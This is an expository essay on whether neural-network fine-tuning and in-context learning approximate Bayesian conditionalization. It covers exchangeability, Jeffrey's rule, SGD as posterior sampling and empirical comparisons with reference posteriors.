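# Do Fine-Tuning and In-Context Learning Approximate Bayesian Conditionalization?

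## What would it mean for a trained model to conditionalize?

Bayesian conditionalization is a rule for revising degrees of belief. When a reasoner learns that a proposition E is true, the rule requires the new probability of each hypothesis to equal its old probability given E. Philosophers debate whether people should follow this rule, and machine-learning researchers compare neural networks against it. A modern network can take in new information in two very different ways, fine-tuning and in-context learning, so the comparison has to be made for each.

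### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model is a neural network that takes in text, cut into words or fragments of words (tokens), and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Engineers score these predictions with a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. The usual choice is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, about 0.69 if it was one half (using natural logarithms), and infinite if it was 0.

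Training lowers the loss in many small steps. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the computer draws a random handful of examples, calculates which small change to the weights would reduce the loss on that handful fastest, makes the change, and draws again. Fine-tuning continues this process on new data, starting from an already trained network. Whatever the network retains from the new data is stored in the changed weights.

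The other way is in-context learning, which leaves the weights unchanged. When a language model's prompt includes worked examples, its predictions for the next case shift to fit them, and they shift back when the examples are removed. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, describe this as predicting new data points from an observed dataset without retraining or fine-tuning.

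### The rule and the theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks conditionalization into two operations on a list of mutually exclusive possibilities. Zeroing sets the probability of every possibility incompatible with E to 0. Rescaling then multiplies all the remaining probabilities by a common factor, so that they again sum to 1. In symbols, whenever P(E) is not zero:

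P_new(H) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(H | E)

Rescaling preserves ratios. If E is true in two possibilities and one was twice as probable as the other beforehand, it stays twice as probable.

Bayes' theorem gives a way to compute the right-hand side: P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / P(E). Here P(H) is the prior, P(H | E) the posterior, and P(E | H) the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The theorem and the rule are easy to confuse. Wu (2026) points out in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* that the theorem is an identity relating probabilities on a specified domain, and that explaining why anyone's later probabilities should equal their earlier conditional ones requires a separate normative theory. A reasoner whose probabilities satisfy the theorem can still learn E and adopt different probabilities from those the rule prescribes.

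The best-known argument for conditionalization is that a bettor who plans to depart from it can end up accepting bets that guarantee a loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this argument and its main rivals directly support a norm on plans (if you have a plan for learning E, it should be to conditionalize), but not a norm on the later act of changing your mind. A language model with fixed weights resembles a complete plan because it already contains a response to every possible prompt. Fine-tuning resembles the later act because it replaces one such plan with another, and nothing in the definition of SGD guarantees that the new plan is the one conditionalization would produce.

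### Seven heads in ten tosses

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias θ, the probability that it lands heads on any toss. Before seeing any tosses, a reasoner considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally probable (a uniform prior). The coin then lands heads in 7 of 10 tosses.

If the bias is θ, any particular sequence with 7 heads and 3 tails has probability θ^7 (1 − θ)^3. Multiplying by the uniform prior changes nothing, so the posterior is proportional to that same expression. It peaks at 0.7, but it is fairly broad, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. To predict the next toss the reasoner averages θ over the posterior:

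P(heads next | 7 heads in 10) = ∫ θ^8 (1 − θ)^3 dθ / ∫ θ^7 (1 − θ)^3 dθ = 8/12

This average is the posterior predictive. It is a little closer to one half than the observed frequency of 7/10 because the posterior still gives some weight to biases well below 0.7. For h heads in n tosses, the same calculation gives (h + 1)/(n + 2).

A Bayesian can also process the tosses one at a time, using each posterior as the prior for the next toss. The probability of heads starts at 1/2. A head moves it to 2/3, a tail after that moves it back to 2/4, and after all ten tosses it is 8/12, whatever their order. This is because conditionalizing on E and then on F gives H the probability P(H and E and F) / P(E and F), and "E and F" is the same proposition as "F and E". So a Bayesian who learns ten facts one by one, in any order, ends up with the same probabilities as if she had learned them all at once. Farquhar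 (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, treats this ability to update step by step as one of the characteristic behaviours to look for in an approximately Bayesian network.

### Exchangeability

The argument just given proves that the order in which someone *learns* fixed facts ("toss 1 was heads", "toss 2 was tails") makes no difference. A second kind of order invariance is that heads-then-tails supports the same predictions as tails-then-heads. The argument doesn't prove this, because the two sequences are different facts about the world. They do support the same predictions in the coin example, but only because the reasoner's probabilities have a further property.

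That property is exchangeability. A sequence of observations is exchangeable when its joint probability stays the same under any reordering:

P(z_1, z_2, ..., z_n) = P(z_σ(1), z_σ(2), ..., z_σ(n)) for every permutation σ

With the uniform prior, for instance, the sequences HHT, HTH and THH each have probability 1/12.

For language models, only this second kind of invariance is substantive. A language model's probability for a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the probability it gives a continuation after a prompt is always the probability of the prompt and continuation together divided by the probability of the prompt. This is the formula for conditionalization. In this weak sense, every language model conditionalizes on its prompt, even one that predicts gibberish. A claim worth testing has to concern hypotheses about what produced the text, such as the bias of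 a coin, and a prior over those hypotheses.

De Finetti's theorem connects the two. If an infinite sequence of observations is exchangeable then, under mild conditions, there is some parameter θ and some prior π over it such that

P(z_1, ..., z_n) = ∫ P(z_1 | θ) × ... × P(z_n | θ) π(θ) dθ

In words, anyone whose probabilities are exchangeable predicts exactly as if the observations were independent draws from a source with an unknown parameter, and as if she were conditionalizing on each draw to learn that parameter. Falck and colleagues use this to turn a vague question into a sharp one. When a prompt holds independent draws from a single source, in-context learning corresponds to a Bayesian model of such draws if and only if the model's distribution over sequences is exchangeable. No one has to find a prior written down somewhere in the weights. (Exchangeability also entails the martingale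 property, a condition on the model's predictions about its own continuations.)

The theorem requires sequences that could continue forever. A pair of tosses that always come out different, with heads first half the time, is exchangeable, but no mixture of coins produces it. The theorem also guarantees that a prior exists, but not that it is sensible. A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 1/2, even after a million straight heads, is exchangeable. Its prior puts all the probability on θ = 1/2, so conditionalization can never move it.

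### When order should matter

A Bayesian reasoner can be sensitive to order, because order is sometimes evidence. Suppose the reasoner gives probability one half to the story above (one coin throughout) and one half to someone having swapped the coin after the seventh toss, with the bias of each coin uniform and independent. If the ten tosses come out as seven heads followed by three tails, that sequence is about 41 times as probable under the swap hypothesis as under the single-coin hypothesis, and the predicted probability of heads on the next toss falls to about 0.21. If the same seven heads and three tails arrive well mixed, for example with two of the heads among the last three tosses, the prediction is about 0.64, and she has conditionalized correctly in both cases.

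So an order effect counts against a model only if the order is irrelevant and the model has been given reason to treat it that way. Order matters in most text, but Falck and colleagues give the example of a randomised clinical trial, whose design ensures that the distribution of outcomes does not depend on the order in which doctors observe the patients.

The other exception concerns uncertain evidence. Conditionalization raises E all the way to probability 1, and much experience is not so obliging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which a gambler believes that the horse Mudrunner excels on muddy courses. A look at the clouds makes her more confident of mud without making her certain. Jeffrey's rule handles such cases by holding fixed the probabilities conditional on mud and on no mud, and reweighting them:

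P_new(A) = e_1 P(A | E_1) + ... + e_n P(A | E_n)

where E_1 to E_n are exclusive alternatives covering all the possibilities and e_1 to e_n are their new probabilities. Put numbers on it: if Mudrunner wins with probability 0.6 in mud and 0.1 otherwise, and the look at the sky lifts the probability of mud from 0.3 to 0.8, the probability of a win goes from 0.25 to 0.50. When one of the e's is 1 the rule reduces to ordinary conditionalization.

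The result of two updates by Jeffrey's rule can depend on their order. The mathematician Carl Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, works with four possibilities that have probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Suppose one experience sets the probability of "1 or 2" to one half, and another sets the probability of "1 or 4" to one half. In that order, "1 or 2" ends at about 0.489, because the second update changes the probability that the first one set. In the reverse order, the "1 or 4" update changes nothing, since 0.1 + 0.4 is already one half, and "1 or 2" ends at exactly 0.5. The two orders agree only when neither update changes the probabilities that the other one sets.

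Whether this is a defect depends on what one takes the input to be. Rudolf Carnap had already pointed out to Jeffrey in the 1950s that a new probability of 0.5 reflects the total evidence, old and new, and so cannot represent what the latest experience alone contributed. The Bayes factor, the ratio of the new odds to the old, represents that contribution better, and Bayes factors can be multiplied in any order with the same result. Wagner's *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* (2002) concludes that the worry about order was unjustified from the start, because the order of updates doesn't matter when identical learning is represented by identical Bayes factors. Marc Lange's defence of the rule, which Cassell's *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism* (2019) revisits, is broadly similar, in that swapping two pieces of evidence in the formula does not swap the experiences behind them.

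This seems right, and it limits how far anyone can use Jeffrey's rule to excuse order dependence in a language model. A prompt that lists definite coin-toss results contains no uncertain evidence in Jeffrey's sense. If the model's answer depends on the order of the tosses, either it treats order as informative or it is not conditionalizing on an exchangeable model of the coin.

### Three claims under one name

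"Neural networks are approximately Bayesian" can mean at least three things, which differ in what has the probabilities, what counts as evidence, and where the prior comes from.

| Claim | Where the probabilities are | Evidence | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight posterior | A distribution over possible settings of the weights | The training data | A distribution over weights before training |
| Training runs | The spread of predictions across many separately trained networks | The training data | Whatever the architecture and random starting weights favour |
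| Single model | The next-token probabilities of one network | Usually the prompt | A distribution over sources of text, implicit in the trained network |

The weight-posterior claim is the most literal application of Bayes' theorem. In Farquhar's notation, θ is all the weights of a network and D is the data. The posterior p(θ | D) is proportional to p(D | θ) p(θ), and a prediction averages over every setting of the weights, weighted by posterior probability. An ordinary trained network is a single setting of the weights, so applying the claim to it requires specifying a distribution from which that setting is drawn, or at least explaining how one setting could represent the whole distribution.

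A toy case shows how much the claims can differ. Suppose a "network" has one weight w, which it outputs as the probability of heads. Trained on the ten tosses, its loss is −7 log w − 3 log(1 − w), which has its minimum at w = 0.7. If a thousand copies start from different points and each trains all the way to the minimum, they all output 0.7. The spread across runs is zero, while the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.13, so the training-runs claim fails badly. Yet a language model that received the ten tosses in its prompt and output 8/12 as the probability of heads would match the posterior predictive exactly, without any distribution over its weights.

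A wrong distribution over weights also does not imply wrong predictions. A common simplification treats all weights as statistically independent, which they rarely are in the true posterior. Farquhar proves that, even under this restriction, a sufficiently wide fully connected network with at least two hidden layers can approximate any predictive distribution arbitrarily closely. His proof shows that such solutions exist but, as he notes, not that practical methods find them. Evidence about the weights and evidence about the predictions therefore have to be assessed separately.

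### How close is close?

No physical system conditionalizes exactly over any interesting set of hypotheses, so everything turns on the word "approximately". The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a correct distribution p and a predicting distribution q it is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

which is the extra log loss that a forecaster should expect from predicting with q when p is correct. It is zero only when the two agree. Take the Bayesian's 8/12 as correct for the eleventh toss: predicting 7/10 instead costs about 0.0026 extra, which is next to nothing. After a single toss that lands heads, however, the Bayesian predicts 2/3 and the observed frequency is 1. Anyone who predicts with the frequency now has an infinite expected loss, since a tail is quite possible and the prediction rules it out.

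KL divergence is not symmetric, so its direction affects which approximation counts as closest. Variational inference, a standard way to fit an approximate posterior q over weights, minimises D(q ‖ p). If the true posterior p has two separate peaks, a single-peaked q fitted this way tends to fit one of them, whereas minimising D(p ‖ q) spreads q over both. One can also measure distance between distributions over weights, between the functions the weights compute, or between predictions. Farquhar sees no reason to regard any of these as the correct distance. Arguments from rationality do not help him choose, because they only separate reasoners who follow the rules of probability from those who do not, and no approximation fully follows them. He proposes judging an approximate posterior by its expected usefulness on tasks that depend on some characteristically Bayesian behaviour.

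Fine-tuning and in-context learning can be judged by two separate standards. The structural standard is whether the learning process shares the form of Bayesian updating, for example by giving the same result for the same evidence in any order when order is irrelevant. The predictive standard is whether the process has a small expected extra log loss compared with a Bayesian who has a specified prior. A process can do well on either and badly on the other. For example, a predictor that always gives a coin a one-half probability of heads fully meets the structural standard, but after seven heads in ten tosses its expected extra loss against the uniform-prior Bayesian is about 0.057. A predictor that computes (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses, then shifts the answer by 0.01 towards the last outcome, violates order invariance on every mixed sequence, but its expected extra loss at the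 same point is about 0.0002.

The two standards also differ in how they depend on the prior. A predictor meets the structural standard if *some* prior would yield its predictions, so even a stubborn or foolish predictor can pass. The predictive standard compares its predictions with those from a particular prior, so a poor choice of prior makes the standard a poor one. Suppose a coin alternates strictly between heads and tails for a thousand tosses. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over coins of fixed bias still predicts heads with probability one half. A language model that spotted the pattern would predict the tosses very well but score terribly on the predictive standard, because its predictions would be far from hers.

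## Does stochastic gradient descent sample from a Bayesian posterior?

Training can produce the distribution over weights that the weight-posterior claim requires. If the step size never shrinks, SGD keeps moving around the minimum of the loss instead of settling there, because each step uses a different small random set of examples (a mini-batch). The weights from many steps late in training therefore form a distribution. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out how to choose the step size so that this distribution resembles the posterior.

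### A spring with noise

Take a model with one weight θ, measured from the value that minimises the loss. Close to the minimum, a smooth loss averaged over N training examples looks like a parabola, L(θ) = aθ²/2, where a is the curvature. Its gradient, aθ, pulls the weight back towards zero as a spring would. SGD estimates this gradient from a mini-batch of B examples, so the estimate has a random error with variance c/B, where c is the variance of the gradient from one example to the next. With a learning rate η (the number that multiplies the gradient in each step), one step is

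θ_new = θ − η(aθ + noise) = (1 − ηa)θ − η × noise

Each step shrinks θ by the factor 1 − ηa and adds new noise with variance η²c/B. Eventually the two effects balance, and the variance v of the weight stops changing:

v = (1 − ηa)² v + η²c/B, so v = ηc / [aB(2 − ηa)] ≈ ηc / (2aB)

The approximation is good when ηa is small. This distribution is stationary, meaning that it stays the same from step to step.

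Now for the posterior. If the loss is log loss and the prior is flat, the posterior is proportional to exp(−N L(θ)), which is a Gaussian with variance 1/(Na). (Any other prior can go into the loss as an extra term, minus its logarithm divided by N.) Equating the two variances gives the learning rate:

ηc / (2aB) = 1/(Na), so η = 2B/(Nc)

The learning rate at which SGD's variance matches the posterior's does not depend on the curvature. With 1000 examples, a batch size of 10 and a gradient-noise variance of 1, that rate is 0.02. These numbers describe, for example, estimating a quantity from 1000 measurements whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. The curvature is then also 1, and the posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.032. At a rate of 0.02, SGD fluctuates around the average measurement with a variance 1% larger than the posterior's, because the learning rate times the curvature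 is not quite zero. At a rate of 0.2, the variance is about eleven times too large, and anyone who treated the spread of the weights as uncertainty would conclude that there had been only 90 measurements.

The match depends on the learning rate η only through ηN/B, where N is the dataset size and B is the batch size. Smith and Le, in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018), treated ηN/B as the noise scale of SGD and predicted that the best batch size is proportional to both the learning rate and the dataset size.

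### More than one weight

With many weights, SGD uses the same learning rate η in steep and flat directions. If the model is correct and the dataset is large, the noise variance c in each direction equals the curvature a in that direction. The spread of SGD, ηc/(2aB), is then the same in every direction, whereas the posterior is wider where the loss is flatter.

Suppose there are two such weights, with curvatures 1 and 0.01, and the dataset and batch size are as before. Mandt and colleagues prove that the learning rate with the smallest KL divergence from the stationary distribution to the posterior is 2B/N divided by the average noise variance per weight. In this example that rate is about 0.04, and it gives SGD about twice the posterior variance in the steep direction and about one fiftieth of it in the flat direction. So even at the best learning rate, SGD greatly underestimates the uncertainty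 in the weight that the data constrain least.

Their remedy is to replace the learning rate with a matrix, a preconditioner, that rescales the steps separately in every direction. If the matrix is proportional to the inverse of the noise covariance, the stationary distribution equals the posterior exactly, given their other assumptions. They tried this on linear and logistic regression with at most 11 input features, and measured the KL divergence between each method's distribution and the posterior:

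| Method | Wine quality | Skin segmentation | Protein structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, best single learning rate | 18.7 | 0.471 | 1000.9 |
| SGD, a separate rate for each weight | 14.0 | 0.921 | 678.4 |
| SGD, full preconditioner | 0.7 | 0.005 | 1.8 |
| Langevin dynamics (explained below) | 2.9 | 0.905 | 4.5 |
| Variational inference | 44.7 | 5.74 | 478.1 |

The full preconditioner does very well, but its number of entries is the square of the number of weights, so a network with a billion weights would need 10^18 entries. Ordinary SGD corresponds to the top row, where the divergence of 1000.9 is too large for the approximation to be useful.

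### What a short fine-tuning run satisfies

The derivation assumes that:

- the gradient noise is Gaussian, with a covariance that stays constant as the weights move;
- the steps are small enough to treat training as continuous;
- the loss is quadratic and curves upwards in every direction;
- the learning rate stays constant, and the run lasts long enough to reach the stationary distribution.

Fine-tuning starts from a network that already works and usually moves the weights only a little, so constant noise and small steps are reasonable assumptions. Gaussian noise is also reasonable if the mini-batches are large, since each gradient is then an average over many examples. The assumption of a quadratic loss is more doubtful, because large networks have many directions along which the loss is flat at the minimum. For example, if two weights affect the output only through their product, doubling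 one and halving the other leaves the output unchanged, so the minimum is a curve rather than a point.

A short run does not reach its stationary distribution. In the two-weight example, three passes through the data take 300 steps. The steep weight covers 98% of its initial distance to the optimum within the first pass, but the flat weight has covered only 11% by the end of the third. Engineers also often lower the learning rate towards zero during the run, which shrinks the cloud to a point regardless of the posterior's shape.

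Running for longer would not be a cure, because of the prior. A run that has reached its stationary distribution has forgotten where it started. But in fine-tuning the starting weights contain everything the network learned before, which is what a Bayesian would use as the prior for the new data. If the loss covers only the new data, a run long enough to satisfy the theorem samples from a posterior in which the earlier training plays no part. A short run does retain the earlier training, but only because it stopped early, and nothing in the theorem says that stopping early weighs old evidence against new correctly. (Variational training can put the earlier posterior into the loss explicitly.)

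### Adding noise on purpose

Langevin dynamics takes a more direct route to the posterior. Welling and Teh introduced the mini-batch version, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, in 2011. It adds artificial Gaussian noise to each step, in the same amount in every direction:

θ_new = θ − η × (estimated gradient) + √(2η/N) × (standard Gaussian noise)

By the same balancing argument as before, the artificial noise alone gives the weight a variance of 1/(Na), which is the posterior variance whatever the curvature. The mini-batch noise adds ηc/(2aB), so the weight's distribution is always somewhat too wide. This excess shrinks to zero with the learning rate, but so does the speed at which the weight moves. In the measurement example, a rate of 0.02 makes the variance twice the posterior variance. Getting within 1% of it requires a rate of 0.0002, and the weight then needs about 5000 steps, or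 50 passes through the data, to lose most of its dependence on its earlier value.

Theorists still use Langevin dynamics to model real training because its stationary distribution is a posterior that they can write down. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) gives the correspondence for a two-layer network. Training at temperature T (the strength of the added noise) samples from a posterior whose assumed data noise has variance T/2. The prior variance for each group of weights is T divided by the group's weight decay, the strength of the pull towards zero during training. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) relies on the same equivalence but notes that the mini-batch noise in ordinary SGD has more structure than the Gaussian noise the theory needs.

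Another caveat, which *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) notes, is that the weights can end up in different places depending on the order of two limits. If training runs forever with a little noise, and the noise then goes to zero, the weights have time to cross every barrier and end up where the posterior concentrates. If the noise goes to zero first, the weights move downhill from their starting point and stay where they stop. A brief fine-tuning run at a low learning rate is much closer to the second case.

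### The structure of the noise

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, gave an early and rather discouraging result about the structure of mini-batch noise. They assume that SGD has a unique steady state and write its density as proportional to exp(−Φ/T), where T = η/(2B) and Φ is some function of the weights. Under a further assumption borrowed from thermodynamics, they prove that Φ equals the training loss if and only if the noise is isotropic (equally strong in all directions). Otherwise, SGD still approximates a posterior with a uniform prior, but for a different loss from the one the engineer chose.

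In the small image classifiers Chaudhari and Soatto examined, the noise was far from isotropic. Its covariance matrix had a rank between 0.3% and 2% of its dimension, so there was practically no noise in nearly all directions. Such noise can also make the weights circulate around a minimum in a preferred direction, whereas under Langevin dynamics they would only jitter. When Chaudhari and Soatto trained a small network on shrunken digit images for 100,000 passes, they found slow periodic movements and correlations that persisted over very long stretches. A steady state can exist despite the circulation, but it isn't the posterior for the original loss.

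In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) study networks that only multiply matrices. These networks are simple enough for exact calculation but still have a complicated loss. They assume that the layers stay balanced and aligned with the target in a particular way, and their simulations show that the main results still hold when this is only roughly true. If the training labels contain noise, each learned feature ends training with a roughly Gaussian distribution, whose variance is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, as in the spring calculation. Without label noise, the distribution collapses to a single point.

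The collapse happens because a network that fits every example perfectly has zero gradient on each one, so the gradient no longer varies between mini-batches and the weights stop moving. This would happen with ten examples as much as with ten million, whereas a posterior that allows for noise in the data should be much wider after ten. So a network that can fit its fine-tuning data perfectly violates the theorem's constant-noise assumption at the minimum, which is where the theorem relies on it. Corlouer and colleagues suspect that the distribution would eventually shrink to a point even with noisy labels.

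Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, are more optimistic. They drop the quadratic loss and describe late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which flat regions trap the weights and slow them down. The key quantity is the local learning coefficient λ. Close to a minimum, the volume of weights with loss below a small threshold ε shrinks like ε^λ, so a smaller λ means more low-loss volume around the minimum. They conclude that the local steady state is related to the posterior by tempering, or raising probabilities to a power and rescaling them. For example, raising probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the power 1/2 and rescaling gives 0.75 and 0.25. Before this correction, SGD concentrates more heavily than the posterior in some regions because it cannot easily reach the others.

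They tested the correspondence by training many copies of a small network to separate two crescent-shaped sets of points. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared the share in each cluster with a posterior estimated by Langevin dynamics. After tempering, the fit was close, with a KL divergence of 0.009. But they chose the measurement scale, which sets the amount of tempering, based on how well the theory matched the SGD runs, and a handful of clusters on a toy problem is not a demanding test. The theory also assumes an approximate steady state and does not fully cover Adam, a common variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight.

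So the 2017 result still describes SGD with persistent noise near a well-behaved minimum. Neither of the newer studies re-establishes the general claim that an ordinary network's weights are a draw from its posterior.

### Counting what the networks compute

The training-runs claim avoids many of these problems because it doesn't require any single run to reach a stationary distribution. The best-known test of this claim is in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020).

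In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers to classify images of handwritten digits as odd or even. After training it on 10,000 images until it made no training errors, they recorded its answers on 100 test images. They treated that string of 100 answers, one of 2^100 (about 10^30) possible strings, as the function the network had learned. They repeated this a million times from new random weights and took the frequency of each string as the probability that SGD reaches that function.

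The Bayesian counterpart is the probability of getting the same function by drawing weights at random and keeping only the draws that fit all 10,000 training images. The prior is the distribution over functions that random initial weights produce. Sampling this way is impractical because almost no random draw would fit. Mingard and colleagues instead used the fact that the outputs of a random network follow a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide. This means that the outputs for any set of images have a joint Gaussian distribution, which can be conditioned on data using only linear algebra. They conditioned the process on the training labels, drew a million sets of outputs for the test images, converted each output to odd or even by its sign, and counted strings again.

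The two counts were very similar. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples made up 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws. Under either procedure, a few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability, and each of these functions typically had probabilities under the two procedures that differed by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues found broadly similar agreement with several variants of SGD and with other architectures, including convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and a recurrent network on film reviews.

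Agreement within a factor of ten is excellent against a range of 10^30 possible functions, but the size of that range may overstate the result. Mingard and colleagues also report that errors on different test images are roughly independent, so the probability of a whole string is close to a product of 100 probabilities, one per image. If so, the match covers only 100 numbers, most of them close to zero or one because most of the images are easy. A factor of ten is also a large error for probabilities used as degrees of belief.

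The training settings also have smaller effects, which Mingard and colleagues call second-order. With Adam, the average test error rose from 1.13% at a batch size of 32 to 2.20% at 128 and 2.67% at 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at 512 lowered the error to 2.14% and made the probabilities of the most probable functions very similar to those at 128, as expected if the noise scale depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size. A Bayesian posterior does not depend on batch size, so any effect of batch size on these probabilities is a departure from Bayesian sampling.

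The agreement also got much worse on a harder problem. When they randomised 20% of the training labels, the functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of the optimiser's. The average error was 5.80% for the Bayesian method and 13.4% for the optimiser. Their explanation is that SGD tracks the posterior when some functions occupy vastly more of the weight space than others, because much larger regions are easier for it to reach. When the differences in size are modest, other features of the optimiser determine where it ends up.

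The method has several limits. It needs small test sets, because the probability of any one string of predictions falls exponentially with its length, and all the main tests had two classes. The Bayesian estimate relies on the infinite-width approximation and, for cross-entropy (log loss), on a further approximation that the researchers consider less accurate. Most importantly, the result can't be assumed to carry over to fine-tuning, because every run started from fresh random weights. Fine-tuning runs of a language model usually all start from the same weights, so they lack the distribution that served as the prior in this experiment and differ mainly in the order of the data.

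### Checks against more exact posteriors

Gradient descent from random starting weights can conditionalize exactly. Suppose a model outputs w1 + w2, its only training example requires an output of 2, and both weights start as independent draws from a standard Gaussian. Gradient descent moves both weights by the same amount until they sum to 2, so their difference never changes. Conditionalizing on "the sum is 2" doesn't change the distribution of the difference either, so each run's final weights are an exact draw from the posterior. Mingard and colleagues credit the general result for linear regression to Matthews and colleagues (2017).

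However, this agreement disappears if w2 starts with a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1. A Bayesian attributes most of the correction to w2, the weight she was less sure of, and her posterior for w1 has mean 0.2 and variance 0.9. Gradient descent still moves both weights equally, so across many runs w1 has mean 1 and variance 2.5. The variance of w1 was 1 before training, so training increased its spread across runs, while the Bayesian became slightly more certain of it.

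Wide networks have the same problem. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent* (Lee et al., 2019) showed that a very wide network trained in small steps behaves like a linear model, and that its predictions across random starts follow a Gaussian distribution. This distribution generally differs from the posterior implied by the random starting weights, although the two coincide when only the last layer is trained. Similar accuracy is weak evidence that the distributions are similar. In their digit experiment, Mingard and colleagues compared the idealised gradient descent of this theory with the exact infinite-width posterior. The average errors were almost the same, 1.69% and 1.61%, but the functions that gradient descent found covered only 77.5% of the posterior probability.

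*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) provides the most careful reference posterior for networks of ordinary width. It uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle moving over the posterior density and then accepts or rejects its final position. Given unlimited time, this method samples the exact posterior. But it uses the whole dataset at every step, and a single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the data, so Izmailov and colleagues spread the work over 512 specialised chips. By a standard diagnostic, separate chains agreed well for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on the CIFAR-10 image dataset and 98% on film reviews. They did not agree at all for some individual weights, so the reference is much better for predictions than for weights.

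Izmailov and colleagues compared the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reference with deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts. The ensembles' predictive distributions differed from the reference, but they were about as close to it as those of Langevin dynamics, and closer than those of standard variational inference. This supports the training-runs claim, because a method with no explicit Bayesian machinery matched the reference about as well as one designed to sample the posterior. It also slightly weakens Hennick and De Baerdemacker's test, which used Langevin dynamics as its reference. A closer match is not always desirable, however. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo networks predicted better than ordinarily trained networks on data like the training data, but surprisingly badly when the test data came from a different distribution.

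### What follows for a single network

Even if the strongest version of the claim were true and every training run delivered an exact draw from the posterior, a single draw could still predict much worse than the posterior predictive. In the example of seven heads in ten tosses, a model that draws one bias from the posterior and predicts with it has an expected extra log loss of about 0.044 compared with the Bayesian prediction. A model that uses the bias that minimizes the loss, and so does not represent uncertainty at all, has an extra log loss of only 0.0026, about seventeen times smaller.

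A match across many runs is therefore useful mainly to people who train many networks and average them. For someone with one network, its usefulness depends on how much the runs would have disagreed. On the digit task the runs mostly agreed, so one run gives nearly the same answers as the average. On inputs where the runs would have disagreed, one network gives only one of the possible answers, and the sampling results don't guarantee that its probability for that answer reflects the disagreement.

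## When does a training update equal a Bayesian update?

In some simple models, a single training step changes an estimate exactly as conditionalizing on the new example would. This differs from sampling results, which concern the spread of the weights over many steps or runs.

### Learning rates that shrink, and learning rates that don't

Suppose someone measures a fixed quantity repeatedly, with Gaussian errors of known size. Her prior is Gaussian, with mean m_0, and carries as much information as k measurements. After n measurements her posterior mean is

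m_n = (k m_0 + x_1 + ... + x_n) / (k + n)

which she can also compute one measurement at a time:

m_n = m_(n−1) + (x_n − m_(n−1)) / (n + k)

The gradient of the squared error (x − m)²/2 with respect to m is m − x, so this update is a step of SGD with learning rate 1/(n + k), and it gives the exact posterior mean every time. The posterior variance is the measurement variance multiplied by this learning rate.

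If the learning rate stays at 0.1, each step multiplies the weight of everything earlier by 0.9. An observation 20 steps back then has 0.9^20, or about 12%, of the weight of the newest one, and the weight of the prior mean shrinks at the same rate. The estimate now also depends on the order of the observations. If the estimate for the earlier coin starts at 1/2 and moves a tenth of the way towards each outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails), seven heads followed by three tails give 0.55, while three tails followed by seven heads give 0.70. The Bayesian estimate with the uniform prior is 0.67 in both cases.

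A constant learning rate can still be right if the measured quantity drifts, because old measurements then deserve less weight. If the drift is random and its standard deviation per step is about a tenth of the standard deviation of the measurement errors, the Bayesian update settles to a constant learning rate of 0.1. Fine-tuning at a constant rate therefore resembles conditionalization by someone who expects the quantity to keep drifting.

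Repeated passes over the same data cause a different error. A Bayesian would not update again on the same ten tosses, but running the shrinking-step rule over them twice gives 15/22, the correct estimate for 14 heads in 20 separate tosses.

### Early stopping as a prior

The previous section left open whether early stopping could sensibly weigh old evidence against new. In linear regression, early stopping has a Bayesian interpretation, though a slightly odd one.

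The loss in linear regression is exactly quadratic, so one can follow each direction of the curvature separately. In a direction with curvature a, t steps of gradient descent at learning rate η leave a fraction (1 − ηa)^t of the initial distance to the optimum. Now give a Bayesian a Gaussian prior centred on the starting weight, with variance s. With N examples, her posterior mean leaves a fraction 1/(1 + Nas) of that distance. Equating the two fractions gives

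s = [(1 − ηa)^(−t) − 1] / (Na) ≈ ηt/N

where the approximation holds if ηat is small. A longer run thus corresponds to a weaker prior. With batches of B examples, ηt/N equals η times the number of passes divided by B, so doubling the passes doubles the prior variance.

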